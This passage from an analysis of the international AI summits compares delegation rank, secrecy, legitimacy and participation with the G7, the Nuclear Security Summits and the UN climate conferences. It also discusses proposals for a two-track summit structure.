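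Leaders also use the summits to address voters at home, not only to negotiate with other governments. In Paris, Macron turned Donald Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" into "plug, baby, plug" to advertise French nuclear power, according to CSIS. JD Vance condemned authoritarian governments that use AI for censorship, which CSIS took as a hint at China, whose vice premier attended the summit.

Hosts want pictures of unity but cannot fully control them. In London, the leaders' walk across St James's Park to lunch produced good photographs. In New Delhi, Modi joined hands with the heads of the AI companies for the cameras, but Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic would not hold each other's hands, as Jett and Perlo reported. Such publicity can embarrass a guest but does not commit anyone to a policy.

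A fixed date can even delay action. Before Bonn, British officials worried that a policy of "waiting for Bonn" would expose every government to criticism. They and the other sherpas agreed to present measures announced in the months before the summit as parts of a common plan. This made sense politically, but it makes it hard to tell which measures the summit caused. The same doubt applies to the investment totals in Paris and New Delhi, because companies had arranged some of the investments earlier.

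### The rank of the delegations at the AI summits

The official lists for Bletchley Park and Seoul name governments but not the people they sent. *World Leaders at the India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (High Commission of India in Colombo, 2026), issued two days before the New Delhi summit, lists 20 leaders who planned to attend. Fifteen were heads of state or government. The others were three vice-presidents, the hereditary prince of Liechtenstein and the crown prince of Abu Dhabi. Reports of at least 20 heads of state and government probably counted all 20 leaders on the list.

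Hürriyet Daily News' *Gov't chiefs and tech leaders gather in Paris for AI summit* (2025) gives the American and Chinese ranks for Paris. The European Commission planned to send its president and two executive vice-presidents, according to Agence Europe's *Paris welcomes Heads of State and European Commissioners for AI Summit* (2025). A dash in the table marks a missing rank.

| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
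|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | British prime minister | South Korean president, British prime minister | French president, Indian prime minister | Indian prime minister |
| United States | vice president | – (on the leaders' call) | vice president | director of the White House science office |
| China | minister, by Matt Clifford's account | – (ministers' day only) | vice premier | no leader on the official list |
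| European Union | Commission president | – (on the leaders' call) | Commission president | no leader on the official list |
| France | – | – (on the leaders' call) | president | president |
| Japan | – (by video) | prime minister, by video message | – | no leader on the official list |
| Heads of state or government besides the hosts | at least 1 in person | at least 2, by video | several dozen | 15 expected |

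Summits with more heads of state did not have more substantive texts. Paris had by far the most leaders, but its statement was vaguer than the one ministers agreed in Seoul. New Delhi had fewer leaders than Paris and an even weaker declaration, so fewer leaders did not consistently mean a stronger text either. As with size, four summits are too few to separate the effect of attendees' rank from the other changes.

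The United States sent its vice president to both Bletchley Park and Paris, but signed at the first and refused at the second. It sent only a science adviser to New Delhi, yet endorsed the text there. A delegate's rank seems to reflect how much a government values the occasion or the host, and it is a poor guide to what that government will accept.

High rank also doesn't always bring authority over policy. The presidents of Estonia and Slovakia, both on the Indian list, hold largely ceremonial offices and could not have ordered their ministries to change policy. Neither the American nor the Chinese president attended any of the three in-person summits. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have made no trade at the AI summits like the one between Carter and Schmidt, who controlled the policies at stake.

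### The Nuclear Security Summits

Leaders used their presence in another way at the nuclear security summits. In Prague in April 2009, US President Barack Obama announced an effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, to keep it from terrorists. Four summits followed, in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. According to the Global Summitry Project's *Improving Nuclear Security* (2021), the summits brought to world leaders a subject that experts had previously handled.

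The Nuclear Security Summits were large. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* reports that 53 heads of state came to the second one, in Seoul. That figure probably counts countries, some of which may have sent deputies, since 47 countries attended the first summit and six more joined for the second.

The leaders issued a consensus communiqué each time, and these texts were as general as theories of large groups would predict. Kutchesfahani and Davenport (2018) call them "more symbolic than substantive". Most of the progress came from promises made separately from the communiqués. Obama had asked each government to bring a "house gift" to the first summit, a national promise to do something specific. From 2012, groups of willing states also offered joint promises, known as "gift baskets", to deal with particular gaps, according to the Arms Control Association's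 *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2018).

A house gift needed no one else's consent, so the least willing state could not weaken it. A leader who arrived without one would also stand out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Security Summits* calls the method pragmatic because it lets states contribute what their circumstances permit, "rather than seeking the lowest common denominator".

Kutchesfahani and Davenport cite a count of more than 935 distinct commitments over the six years. The White House's *Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) gives over 260 national commitments at the first three summits and nearly 90 at the last, or about 350 in all. That figure leaves out joint promises, which the larger count probably includes once for each state that signed. The White House also reported that governments had carried out more than three-quarters of the first 260, or at least 195. That estimate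 comes from the government that started the series, but many of the results are physical and fairly easy to verify. *About NSS*, on the 2016 summit's official site, lists security upgrades at 32 buildings that stored weapons-usable material and radiation detectors at 328 border crossings, airports and seaports.

It is harder to establish how much of this the summits caused. The Council on Foreign Relations wondered whether the method mainly encouraged governments to pick "low-hanging fruit", meaning the steps that were easiest or already planned. Rohlfing heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that campaigns on nuclear dangers. In *Nuclear Security Summits*, Rohlfing credits the summits with important commitments to eliminate thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, while accepting that they did not achieve all their goals. The leaders did at least plan for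 the end of their involvement. In 2016 they adopted five action plans for existing international bodies and set up a contact group to follow up the promises, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit*.

This method suits the AI summits better than anything in the G7's history, because it produced specific action without needing a binding text or a small group. A host could ask every leader to bring one dated promise, such as funding a testing institute or requiring companies to report serious incidents. The commitments companies made in Seoul already resemble a gift basket.

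The AI summits differ from the nuclear summits in two important ways. Governments own or license the buildings where nuclear material is kept, but private companies hold most frontier models, so some of the most useful commitments would have to come from the companies. Obama also sponsored the nuclear summits for six years and hosted the first and last. The AI series changes its host and theme each time, so a government that broke a promise made at one summit might never have to explain itself at the next.

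### Meeting in person or by video

Diplomats find much of the value of meeting in person outside the formal session. At Birmingham the leaders finished their agenda quickly and had time for private conversations. On the sidelines, negotiators worked on a dispute between the EU and the United States over American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and the two sides reached a formal agreement the day after the summit. In London in 1977 the leaders spent a morning in the State Dining Room while their delegations waited elsewhere in the building and were not called in.

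Personal contact does not always help. Carter and Schmidt had some famous rows, and Callaghan could not repair their relationship, though he praised Carter to Schmidt at every opportunity. Leaders who know each other can also talk frankly at a distance. In a long telephone call in April 1978, Callaghan told Carter he feared that Europe was turning away from the dollar, and delicately warned him that Schmidt was disaffected with the United States.

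In Malis and Smith's (2021) formal model, a foreign power can grant or withhold a visit to a leader who faces a domestic challenger. A visit suggests that the leader has foreign support, so the leader may make a concession to get one. When the two governments bargain in private, the challenger sees whether the visit happens but may not learn what the leader conceded. This secrecy makes such exchanges possible, and in the model they always benefit the foreign power.

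The model concerns visits between two governments, but the hosts of AI summits also want important guests. If a vice president's attendance would make the summit look successful, that government can ask for something in return, such as milder wording in the summit's text. Attending by video gives the host less prestige, so it should give the guest less bargaining power. This is inferred from the model, and no published record shows that a government traded its attendance at an AI summit for changes to the text.

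The three countries that joined the Bletchley leaders' group by video backed the same testing statement as the others. One of them, Japan, had set up its safety institute by February 2024, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Joining remotely evidently did not prevent agreement, though all three may have intended to agree anyway.

The Seoul leaders' call suggests the limits of meeting by video. Kishida's recorded message reviewed the G7's work on AI, Japan's guidelines for business and its new institute. A recorded message can support a finished text, but its sender cannot respond to an objection. Video therefore seems good enough for a non-binding declaration that sherpas have already negotiated. It would be a worse choice for a bargain like the one at Bonn, where leaders had to trust each other to carry out unpopular policies. It also gives two delegations no chance to settle other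 matters in the corridor.

### Open and closed doors

David Stasavage's *Open-door or closed-door* (2004) uses game theory to compare public and private negotiations. A representative may know that a compromise is the best available result, while the people he represents do not know whether he shares their interests. If they are watching, he has a reason to prove his loyalty by taking a hard line, even when that makes the talks more likely to fail. Behind closed doors, they cannot see him take a hard line, so he is freer to settle.

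Negotiating behind closed doors makes representatives less accountable, because a public that sees only the result cannot easily tell whether its representative got the best deal or gave way too soon. Stasavage found support for his hypotheses in eighteenth-century disputes about whether parliaments should publish their debates, and in the more recent argument over opening the EU's Council of Ministers to the public. He chose these historical cases to test the logic, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it determines the outcome of a negotiation.

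Fingleton and Raith's *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In their model, the public doubts the negotiator's skill at judging what the other side will accept. Less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively when the public can watch, to look more capable than they are.

Bonn depended on closed doors in this way. Schmidt publicly pretended to be reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he privately wanted the stimulus. If German voters had been able to listen, he could not have "let himself be pushed". Because the talks were private, voters also could not hold him responsible for a policy he had chosen. The secrecy extended inside governments. In 1978 Schmidt told Callaghan about his plan for a European monetary system and asked him not to tell the British finance minister, so Callaghan prepared his response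 with two other officials.

Private talks can also harm governments that are left out of them. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of trade flows in World Trade Organization disputes since 1995, starts from evidence that governments are more likely to settle in private, but argues that privacy also lets them strike deals that disadvantage others. The testing statement at Bletchley Park did not redirect trade, but if ten governments privately agreed how to test models, companies elsewhere might later have to meet standards their own governments had no part in writing.

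Secrecy at the AI summits has mostly served a purpose other than compromise. The Bletchley roundtables came after the declaration, and meeting in private encouraged frankness there. Stasavage's argument applies to the earlier drafting, which officials also did in private. But private drafting did not get the United States and Britain to sign the Paris statement.

Public speeches probably did little harm to the summit texts, because leaders usually spoke after the drafting was finished. The risk would grow if a host asked leaders to negotiate in an open plenary. Vance could hardly have accepted stronger wording on European regulation an hour after attacking it on camera.

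Negotiating behind closed doors weakens accountability more, in one respect, for a non-binding text than for a treaty. Governments usually have to submit a treaty to their parliaments, which can ask what the negotiators gave up. A summit declaration is normally a political promise that needs no vote. The EU's records of how its members discussed and approved the Paris statement suggest a remedy. Other governments could publish the same information after a summit without broadcasting the negotiations.

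## Who has to take part for a summit to be legitimate

Governments negotiated the main declarations of all four summits in private, and few of them had to defend the result before a parliament. How much that matters depends on what makes a summit legitimate. The British government stressed the expertise of its guests, the French government stressed the range of countries and groups it had consulted, and the Indian government stressed the number of people who attended.

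### Three sources of legitimacy

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. A summit could have either kind of legitimacy without the other. Publicity might persuade people that it represented them when it did not, and a fair summit might not be widely seen as legitimate because few people heard about it.

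Political scientists who study the EU distinguish three grounds for such a right. Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from how well the decision solves their problems. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added "throughput" legitimacy for what happens in between. It depends on whether decision-makers work efficiently, answer for their decisions, let citizens see what they are doing and consult organised groups.

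Improving participation, procedure or results can help or harm the other two. A host that publishes its drafts makes the process more open and may get a better text, but it may also lose governments that refuse to bargain in public. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, argued that good procedure is indispensable but cannot replace participation or results. By that reasoning, publishing a summit's minutes would not make up for a declaration without substance.

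Because the world has no elected parliament like the EU's, Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that an international institution is legitimate only if everyone has an equal say in it. They also reject the idea that the consent of states is enough. Their standard presumes that an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. The institution must also respect basic human rights, bring benefits that people could not otherwise get, and live up to its stated procedures and goals, a condition they call institutional integrity. They expect it to keep revising its goals in response to outside critics.

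This standard was designed for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which issue rules and penalize violations. The AI summits do neither, so a declaration that AI carries risks needs much less authority than a trade ruling. A summit text would need more authority if it became the basis for rules, as the Bletchley testing statement could if governments made the tests compulsory.

### The case for a bigger guest list

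The argument that more participants give a summit more legitimacy has five steps:

1. People whom AI affects should have some influence over decisions about it.
2. A larger summit admits more of those people.
3. Those it admits can put their case.
4. Putting their case changes what governments agree.
5. The governments that sign speak for their publics.

Few critics of the summits would dispute that affected people should have influence. The argument's other four steps are claims about how summits work, and each has been wrong about at least one of them.

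### Who gets to the venue

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Rishi Sunak in an open letter that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities most affected by AI and had involved civil society groups only in a "selective and limited" way. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International and several international trade union confederations among the signatories. Cantwell-Corn works for Connected by Data, a British campaign group that coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions.

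The complaint is weaker if judged by numbers alone, because the guest list had 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 companies and industry bodies. But universities and research institutes took many of the 46 places, and Kate Bell of the TUC said the organisers had denied unions proper representation. The signatories also objected to the programme, which concentrated on the most powerful models. They wanted the summit to discuss people losing jobs or loans because of an algorithm. Mozilla signed the letter although it was on the guest list, so being invited did not settle the objection.

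For most of the week, people could attend the New Delhi summit without an invitation, but they still had to travel there and find somewhere to stay. Apar Gupta, who founded the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, reported that some hotel rooms in the city had reached $6,000 a night (Gupta (2026), *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*). The dates also clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Free registration saves little for a Kenyan data worker who would have to pay for a flight and a week's accommodation, so opening the summit mainly helped people who lived nearby or whose employers paid.

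Holding the next summit in Geneva could make this worse. Alanoca and Okolo point out that the city is one of the world's most expensive and that visas will also be a barrier, and they call for support for the participants who need it most. Late notice is another difficulty. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only during the New Delhi summit. Without a settled way of choosing hosts, they write, civil society groups can only react to each summit and struggle to plan or pay for sustained work.

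A crowd is also a poor sample of the public. Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, wrote in *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* (Deccan Herald, 2026) that organisers had "shipped in" students to raise the New Delhi numbers. In 2023, her group instead set up the People's Panel on AI, in which 11 members of the public, chosen to be representative, followed events around the Bletchley summit and then made recommendations.

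Eleven people are too few to reflect every opinion. If one person in ten holds a view, there is about a 31 per cent chance (0.9^11) that a random panel of 11 includes nobody who holds it. But a panel chosen to resemble the public has a better claim to speak for it than hundreds of thousands of visitors who chose to attend, because the organisers know whom the panel is meant to represent. A panel is also cheap enough for any host to run.

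### Attending and speaking

Gupta's article, published the day before the New Delhi summit opened, gives the best evidence of who controlled the programme. It draws on an analysis of 793 public events. Sinha (2026) credits this analysis to the Internet Freedom Foundation in *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*. Government bodies, including technical and academic institutions aligned with the government, helped to organise about 40 per cent of the events. Multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35 per cent.

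That makes roughly 317 events for government and 278 for industry. If the categories do not overlap, about 200 remain for everyone else, including independent universities, international organisations, think tanks and campaigners. According to Sinha, the total is larger than the official count of just over 500 sessions because the analysis also covered side events.

The organiser of an event usually picks its subject and speakers, so these shares are some evidence of influence over the programme. They do not show who spoke, since a ministry can invite its critics onto a panel. Gupta also searched the programme for key words and found "innovation" and "growth" throughout, while "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level plenaries. He calls this check rough, and a title is weak evidence of what people discussed. His clearest evidence of a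 difference in rank is that chief executives had a roundtable with the prime minister, while labour leaders and human rights groups had no equivalent meeting.

Hickok and colleagues are kinder to the Indian organisers, crediting them with accepting civil society sessions both in the main programme and around it. Hickok and colleagues' own side event drew more than 400 people from research, campaigning, business and government. No earlier summit gave civil society groups so much time to speak. But the organisers did not admit these groups on the day Modi addressed the heads of state and senior executives. Alanoca and Okolo add that the summit's only all-women panel, where Alondra Nelson criticised this exclusion, was held in a distant room during the last session of the last day.

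The groups therefore spoke mainly to each other. At Bletchley far fewer could speak, but those who did sat at small tables with ministers and company executives. Tennison now writes that Bletchley came closest to bringing AI's advocates face to face with their critics, a judgment that carries weight because her organisation had attacked that summit as a closed event.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, argues that hosts have consistently reserved the second day for closed talks between governments and companies, with very few campaigners present. This fits Bletchley well. It fits Paris less well, because reporters covered the leaders' speeches there, and in Seoul the private leaders' call took place on the first day. The institute is right about the general pattern, though, because each host has put its most senior guests in the part of the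 summit that is hardest to enter.

### Speaking and shaping the text

Governments have been more willing to consult outsiders than to involve them in drafting. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government planned 24 events with partners such as the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK, and ministers attended most of them. Hundreds of people took part, and others sent questions online. The partners were British, however, and the government said it aimed to hear the widest range of "domestic voices".

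Its summary of these events, which it updated on the eve of the summit, mentions jobs, bias, deepfakes and the market power of large companies. Officials added that an item might reflect one participant's view, that they had not checked whether others agreed, and that nobody had to supply evidence. Readers therefore cannot tell which concerns were common. Governments had also settled the declaration before the delegates sat down, which left little time for the summary to affect it.

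One of the participants' requests was for a joint assessment of the worldwide evidence on AI risks, and two days later the ministers backed the "State of the Science" report. British officials may have had the idea already, so this does not prove that the events led to the report. Tennison also sees the influence of the few campaigners at Bletchley in the chair's summary of the discussions, which was not binding but put their concerns on record.

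The leaders' declaration in Seoul affirmed "the importance of active multi-stakeholder collaboration", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* (2024). But far fewer universities and campaign groups took part than at Bletchley. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the magazine that the lack of union and civil society representation had "not necessarily been remedied". He was also worried about the new AI safety institutes, where such groups had little contact with the leadership and little presence on boards.

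The French government consulted on a far larger scale, but its contact groups worked mainly on projects, not on the statement. Hickok and colleagues describe the working groups' impact as variable and say access to the main summit was restricted. The public-interest AI foundation that emerged had €400 million for five years, or €80 million a year. Tennison compares this with the more than $200 billion invested in AI in 2025. The foundation's annual funding is less than 0.05 per cent of that sum.

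India invited non-profits, think tanks and civil society associations, among others, to run events before the summit, and IndiaAI's call for proposals offered them an active role in shaping the summit's "deliberations and outcomes". Hickok and colleagues concluded afterwards that these discussions had barely any connection to decisions on the main agenda. They call this a "participation paradox", in which hosts increasingly invite campaigners to speak but leave them out when setting the agenda and making decisions. Hickok and colleagues took part themselves and want a larger role for groups like theirs, but no published draft or negotiating record contradicts their account.

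| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the summit | 24 events, mainly for British participants | – | public consultation; contact groups; meetings with over 500 organisations | official pre-summit events; working and expert groups |
| Official sessions | 46 academic and civil society organisations invited | 9 such organisations | selected guests on both days | many sessions of their own; no entry on the leaders' day |
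| Drafting the declaration | no published role | no published role | no role in the EU's records | no published role |

Buchanan and Keohane's condition of institutional integrity is harder to meet for hosts that promise more openness. A government that promises to democratise AI and then excludes campaigners on the main day has broken its word, whereas one that promises a small expert meeting and holds one has kept it, even if others dislike the format. A single lapse would not make an institution illegitimate by their standard, but hosts have now fallen short of their promises at several summits.

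Taking part without influence can leave campaigners worse off, because the host can cite their presence as proof of consultation. A month before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute asked whether civil society groups should engage with it or focus instead on national and local campaigns. The institute still saw some use in the summit as a place to challenge the official themes.

Groups would have more reason to come if a host published a draft, accepted written comments and said which ones it had rejected. Hickok and colleagues recommend learning from internet governance, including NetMundial, a 2014 meeting in São Paulo whose organisers put a draft text online for comment. Taking comments online would cost little and would help people who could not afford the trip. But governments might then do their real bargaining elsewhere.

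### A government's signature and its public's consent

Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including India, China and the United States. Their governments govern well over half of the world's people, but their endorsement does not show that most of humanity agreed to the declaration. Buchanan and Keohane point out that many governments are undemocratic and abuse their citizens' rights, and that such governments cannot give an agreement legitimacy they lack themselves. China's signature at Bletchley was useful because the Chinese government controls what Chinese companies may do, but it is not evidence of what Chinese citizens think about AI.

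The consent of an elected government carries more weight than that of an unelected one, though the link to voters weakens with each official who acts on their behalf. Almost no French or Polish voters had the wording of the Paris statement in mind when they voted. Buchanan and Keohane accept that some distance between voters and officials is unavoidable even within a country, and conclude that the consent of democracies is not sufficient for legitimacy.

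They also doubt how freely weak states consent. Staying out of the World Trade Organization does a poor country serious harm, so joining is hardly voluntary. Staying out of an AI declaration does almost no harm. Governments therefore consent more freely to a summit text than to trade rules, but their consent is weaker evidence of support, since they may sign simply because they have no reason to refuse.

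Even a democratic government answers mainly to its own voters. The ten countries behind the Bletchley testing statement did not represent people elsewhere who use the same models. Julian David of techUK, who praised the summit, told Computer Weekly that future testing should not become a system run by the more powerful countries (*AI Safety Summit review*). Buchanan and Keohane regard this as a general flaw in relying on democratic consent, because it can make institutions answer to the rich at the expense of the world's poorest people.

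The American and British refusals to sign the French statement in Paris do not by themselves make it illegitimate by this standard, because Buchanan and Keohane allow a few democracies to stay outside an institution. The missing American signature reduced the statement's likely effect more than its legitimacy.

### Whether inclusion changes public opinion

People may also respect a body more because they hear that outsiders took part. Thomas Bernauer, who led the study of 211 environmental treaties, tested this with Robert Gampfer in survey experiments on global environmental policy. They varied what people read about the involvement of civil society groups and found that reading that they were involved raised public support. In a later experiment in four countries, Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg asked about international bodies dealing with the economy, security and climate.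 Both a body's procedures and its performance affected how legitimate people thought it was.

This supports Schmidt's view that procedure and results both count. But people in such experiments react to a short description, and few citizens ever read a description of a summit. News reports from New Delhi gave far more space to queues, investment and the chief executives than to the working groups. If hearing about participation is enough to raise support, a host government can also gain support by advertising consultation that changed nothing. The summit would then be legitimate only in the sociological sense.

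### Whether AI companies should have a seat

Nobody elects AI companies, and they do not represent the people their products affect. The case for inviting them is practical, since they know the most about their models, they decide what to release, and only they can promise to change their own conduct. Velasco and colleagues want the leading developers to join the part of the summit on advanced AI, as observers if only states can be members. Two of the memo's many co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from taking part, though most were academics or policy researchers.

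The AI Now Institute notes that the industry leaders who attend the summits deliberately ignore other international forums on AI. If they skipped the summits too, ministers and campaigners would lose one of their few chances to question them together, as the Dutch digital minister did at Bletchley.

Opponents reply that companies should not help to write the rules that will govern them. Davies compares AI with drug regulation, where companies take part in safety testing but a regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough and can keep a product off the market. He told Computer Weekly that under a voluntary system the companies "have all the leverage", because they can walk away. He wanted governments to negotiate no further with developers until they had given regulators the power to refuse approval.

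Cantwell-Corn called voluntary commitments a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. He thought the industry's influence extended beyond the guest list. Companies fund much academic AI research and control the computing power it needs, so even independent experts may have learned to see the issues as the companies do. On that view, replacing an executive with a professor would change less than it seems, and governments would need to pay for expertise that does not depend on the industry.

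Jamie Moles, of the security firm ExtraHop, told Computer Weekly that he would rather the heads of AI companies publicly set out how they would make the technology safe, because politicians think in the short term and do not fully understand it. But he was unimpressed by the Seoul commitments, and cited OpenAI's decision to disband its team on long-term risks. Eleanor Lightbody, who runs the legal AI company Luminance, objected that the large developers could not be left to assess themselves and that start-ups needed a place as well.

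Companies have the strongest case for taking part in a summit when they are making promises about themselves. Nobody else could have promised in Seoul that Amazon or Anthropic would publish a safety framework. The companies' case is much weaker when governments are writing a text on what level of risk is acceptable, because companies have a direct interest in a lenient answer. Governments could hear their evidence and then finish the drafting without them, as a medicines regulator does.

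Much of the anger at the summits concerns unequal access more than the companies' presence. In New Delhi the chief executives spoke on the day civil society groups could not enter, and Gupta argues that the programme gave multinational companies the same standing as governments. The executives could have given the same speeches on a platform shared with union leaders and human rights lawyers, who could have challenged them.

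### Whether results matter more

Some people would accept a narrow meeting if it worked. If a dozen officials and engineers prevented an AI-assisted biological attack, few of the people they saved would complain about who had been invited. Scharpf made a milder version of this argument about the EU. He thought that both participation and results were necessary, but that the EU should rely mainly on results because Europeans lacked the shared identity that makes people accept being outvoted by each other. That shared identity is even weaker worldwide. Chatham House makes a similar case for small expert meetings.

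The two most exclusive summits, at Bletchley and in Seoul, also produced the most detailed promises, which gives some support to the case for exclusivity. Tennison herself thinks Bletchley came closest to concrete government commitments with real requirements for technology companies.

But those closed meetings had mixed results, and any defence of the small format based on results has to include the missing safety frameworks and risk thresholds. The New Delhi summit is hard to defend that way because its declaration required little of anyone, so its claim to legitimacy rests heavily on participation.

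People also disagree on which results to count. The Bletchley organisers wanted protection against catastrophic misuse and loss of control, while the open letter called for protection from unfair dismissal and police surveillance. A summit could fully achieve the first aim and do nothing for the second. Under Schmidt's definition of output legitimacy, policies must fit citizens' values as well as work, so somebody has to find out what those values are before officials choose the goal.

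Hosts ask governments, companies and the public to support a summit's plans before anyone knows whether the plans will work, so their support can rest only on the summits' past record and the fairness of the procedure. The series is three years old and has no permanent staff to follow up promises from one host to the next. Hickok and colleagues say that this lack of monitoring leaves groups unsure whether taking part achieves anything.

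Chatham House warns that small meetings, which it proposes, can reproduce the inequalities of power that already obstruct AI governance. Experts from a few rich countries might write excellent safety tests, but a regulator in Nairobi or Dhaka would still need staff to run them and a reason to trust them.

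## Putting a small negotiating group inside a large event

A host can combine small and large meetings. A few governments can negotiate while everyone else follows a wider programme, as happened with the leaders' group at Bletchley Park. Experts can also settle a proposal in small meetings and take it to a large one later. Advocates have set out both ideas in detail, and the UN climate conferences have used similar arrangements for thirty years.

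### The two-track proposal

Velasco and colleagues want to make the split permanent and give it written rules. Their Track 1 would cover the governance of "advanced AI", meaning systems that match or exceed the most capable ones today. Track 2 would cover how such systems could serve the public and how they might affect society. Henry de Zoete, a lead author, was a British sherpa for the Seoul summit, so the proposal partly formalises an arrangement he had helped to run.

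Membership of Track 1 would depend on a country's AI capabilities, its expert talent, its legal authority over leading developers and its current or forthcoming AI rules. The memo names 16 likely members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the UK and the US. All of them except China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the UAE backed the Bletchley testing statement.

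| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | risks that cross borders, compatible regulation, geopolitical questions | public benefits and effects on society |
| States | about 16, chosen by criteria | a wider group that the host invites or Track 1's committee proposes |
| Agenda | a committee of Track 1 members | the host |
| Results | agreements and political declarations | other results, such as joint projects |
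| Between summits | a yearly interim meeting | open to the host |

The plan also includes less visible measures for continuity. Track 1 members would choose each host two years ahead by voting on competing bids from one region at a time. The previous, current and next hosts would plan the agenda together, an arrangement diplomats call a troika. A small staff would stay in place between summits, and ministers and technical experts would meet during that time to check progress on earlier promises. The Seoul ministers' risk thresholds lapsed partly because nobody was responsible for checking progress on them.

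The proposal is weakest on how to separate the tracks. None of the criteria has a threshold, and one table of options lists computing power as a possible test with a question mark after it. The list includes no African or Latin American country, not even Kenya, which belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Velasco and colleagues say the criteria must be reviewed periodically but don't specify who should do it. If the members do, they will have little reason to admit a country that might disagree with them.

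The memo would let only Track 1 members bid to host, which could be awkward. The rule would have excluded Switzerland, which will host the next summit. Yet the memo also recommends neutral venues that the major AI powers will attend, and few countries fit that description better than Switzerland. The UAE, which will host in 2028, is on the Track 1 list.

The large track might also become ceremonial. Velasco and colleagues advise governments to concentrate their political declarations in Track 1, so most visiting ministers could not negotiate the summit's main text. The Track 1 committee could even suggest which of them to invite. Velasco and colleagues respond that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions with a broader remit on AI. That is true, but a seat at the UN gives a Ghanaian minister no influence over a testing agreement that 16 other governments are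 writing.

The host could also neglect Track 1 in favor of Track 2. It would set the Track 2 agenda and keep the final say over the summit's results, and France and India both had strong reasons to focus on the parts that attracted investment and crowds. A host with similar priorities might reduce Track 1 to a brief side meeting.

If governments kept to the plan, Track 1 would include China, whose absence was the main gap in the Bletchley leaders' group. Any agreement would probably be less detailed as a result. Matt Clifford had defended a group of like-minded states, arguing that testing is intrusive and suits countries that already cooperate on security. A text that both Washington and Beijing accepted would apply to nearly all the leading developers, but it would more likely cover incident reporting or shared warnings than inspection of each other's models.

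Its legitimacy would depend on how much influence Track 2 had over the text. Ministers in the larger group would have some influence without a vote if they saw a draft and received written answers to their objections, but the proposal doesn't include this step.

### Small meetings first, large ones later

Chatham House proposes holding the small meeting before the large one, an approach it calls "splintering to scale". Experts or neighbouring governments first work out and test a solution. States with a reputation for building consensus, such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland, then promote it. A big summit is the place to adopt the solution once people trust it.

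Some of these small meetings already take place. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI was due to hold its annual conference the week after the New Delhi summit, with scientists from China among the participants. Other groups are working on technical standards for AI safety, or trying to agree on "red lines" that no developer should cross, such as building AI that helps bioterrorists. Chatham House expects this work to produce practical tools sooner than agreed principles.

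Under the two proposals, states join Track 1 because of their power over AI, while scientists join expert meetings because of their knowledge and can change their minds without affecting national prestige. Expert meetings can also begin without anyone's permission, so they do not have to wait for governments to agree on a membership list.

The difficult step is carrying agreement from the small meeting to the large one. The best test so far is the International AI Safety Report, which ministers commissioned, scientists wrote and governments then received. It worked well as a shared body of evidence. Chatham House holds up scientist-led work of this kind as a model, but notes that the United States did not back the report. The experts' agreement had not carried over to the government with authority over most of the leading AI companies.

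Chatham House's fallback argument is that a serious AI incident may come before any international agreement, and that governments would then use whatever plans were ready. On that view, a well-tested procedure for sharing information about a dangerous model is worth having even if no summit has endorsed it. This is plausible, but officials who could use the plans would need to have them, and regional or expert meetings do not automatically include those officials.

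This route should therefore produce detailed documents and, at first, no commitments. Its legitimacy is easier to defend than Track 1's while the experts only advise. It becomes harder to defend once a summit adopts their standard and countries that had no expert taking part have to accept it.

### How the climate conferences grew

The countries that joined the UN's 1992 climate convention have met almost every year since 1995 at a Conference of the Parties, or COP. The figures below are rounded from the UN climate secretariat's published totals, which for recent years vary with the stage of the count.

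| Conference | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1995 | about 4,000 | a mandate to negotiate targets for industrialised countries |
| Kyoto, 1997 | about 10,000 | the Kyoto Protocol, with binding targets for those countries |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | about 27,000 | an accord that the conference did not adopt |
| Cancún, 2010 | about 12,000 | formal adoption of much of that accord |
| Paris, 2015 | about 30,000 | the Paris Agreement |
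| Glasgow, 2021 | nearly 40,000 | a pact that included reducing coal power |
| Dubai, 2023 | more than 80,000 | a call to move away from fossil fuels |
| Baku, 2024 | more than 50,000 | a new target for climate finance |

These totals count people with badges for the UN's part of the venue and leave out the public area that the host runs next door. They are closer to a count of delegates and side-event participants than to New Delhi's footfall.

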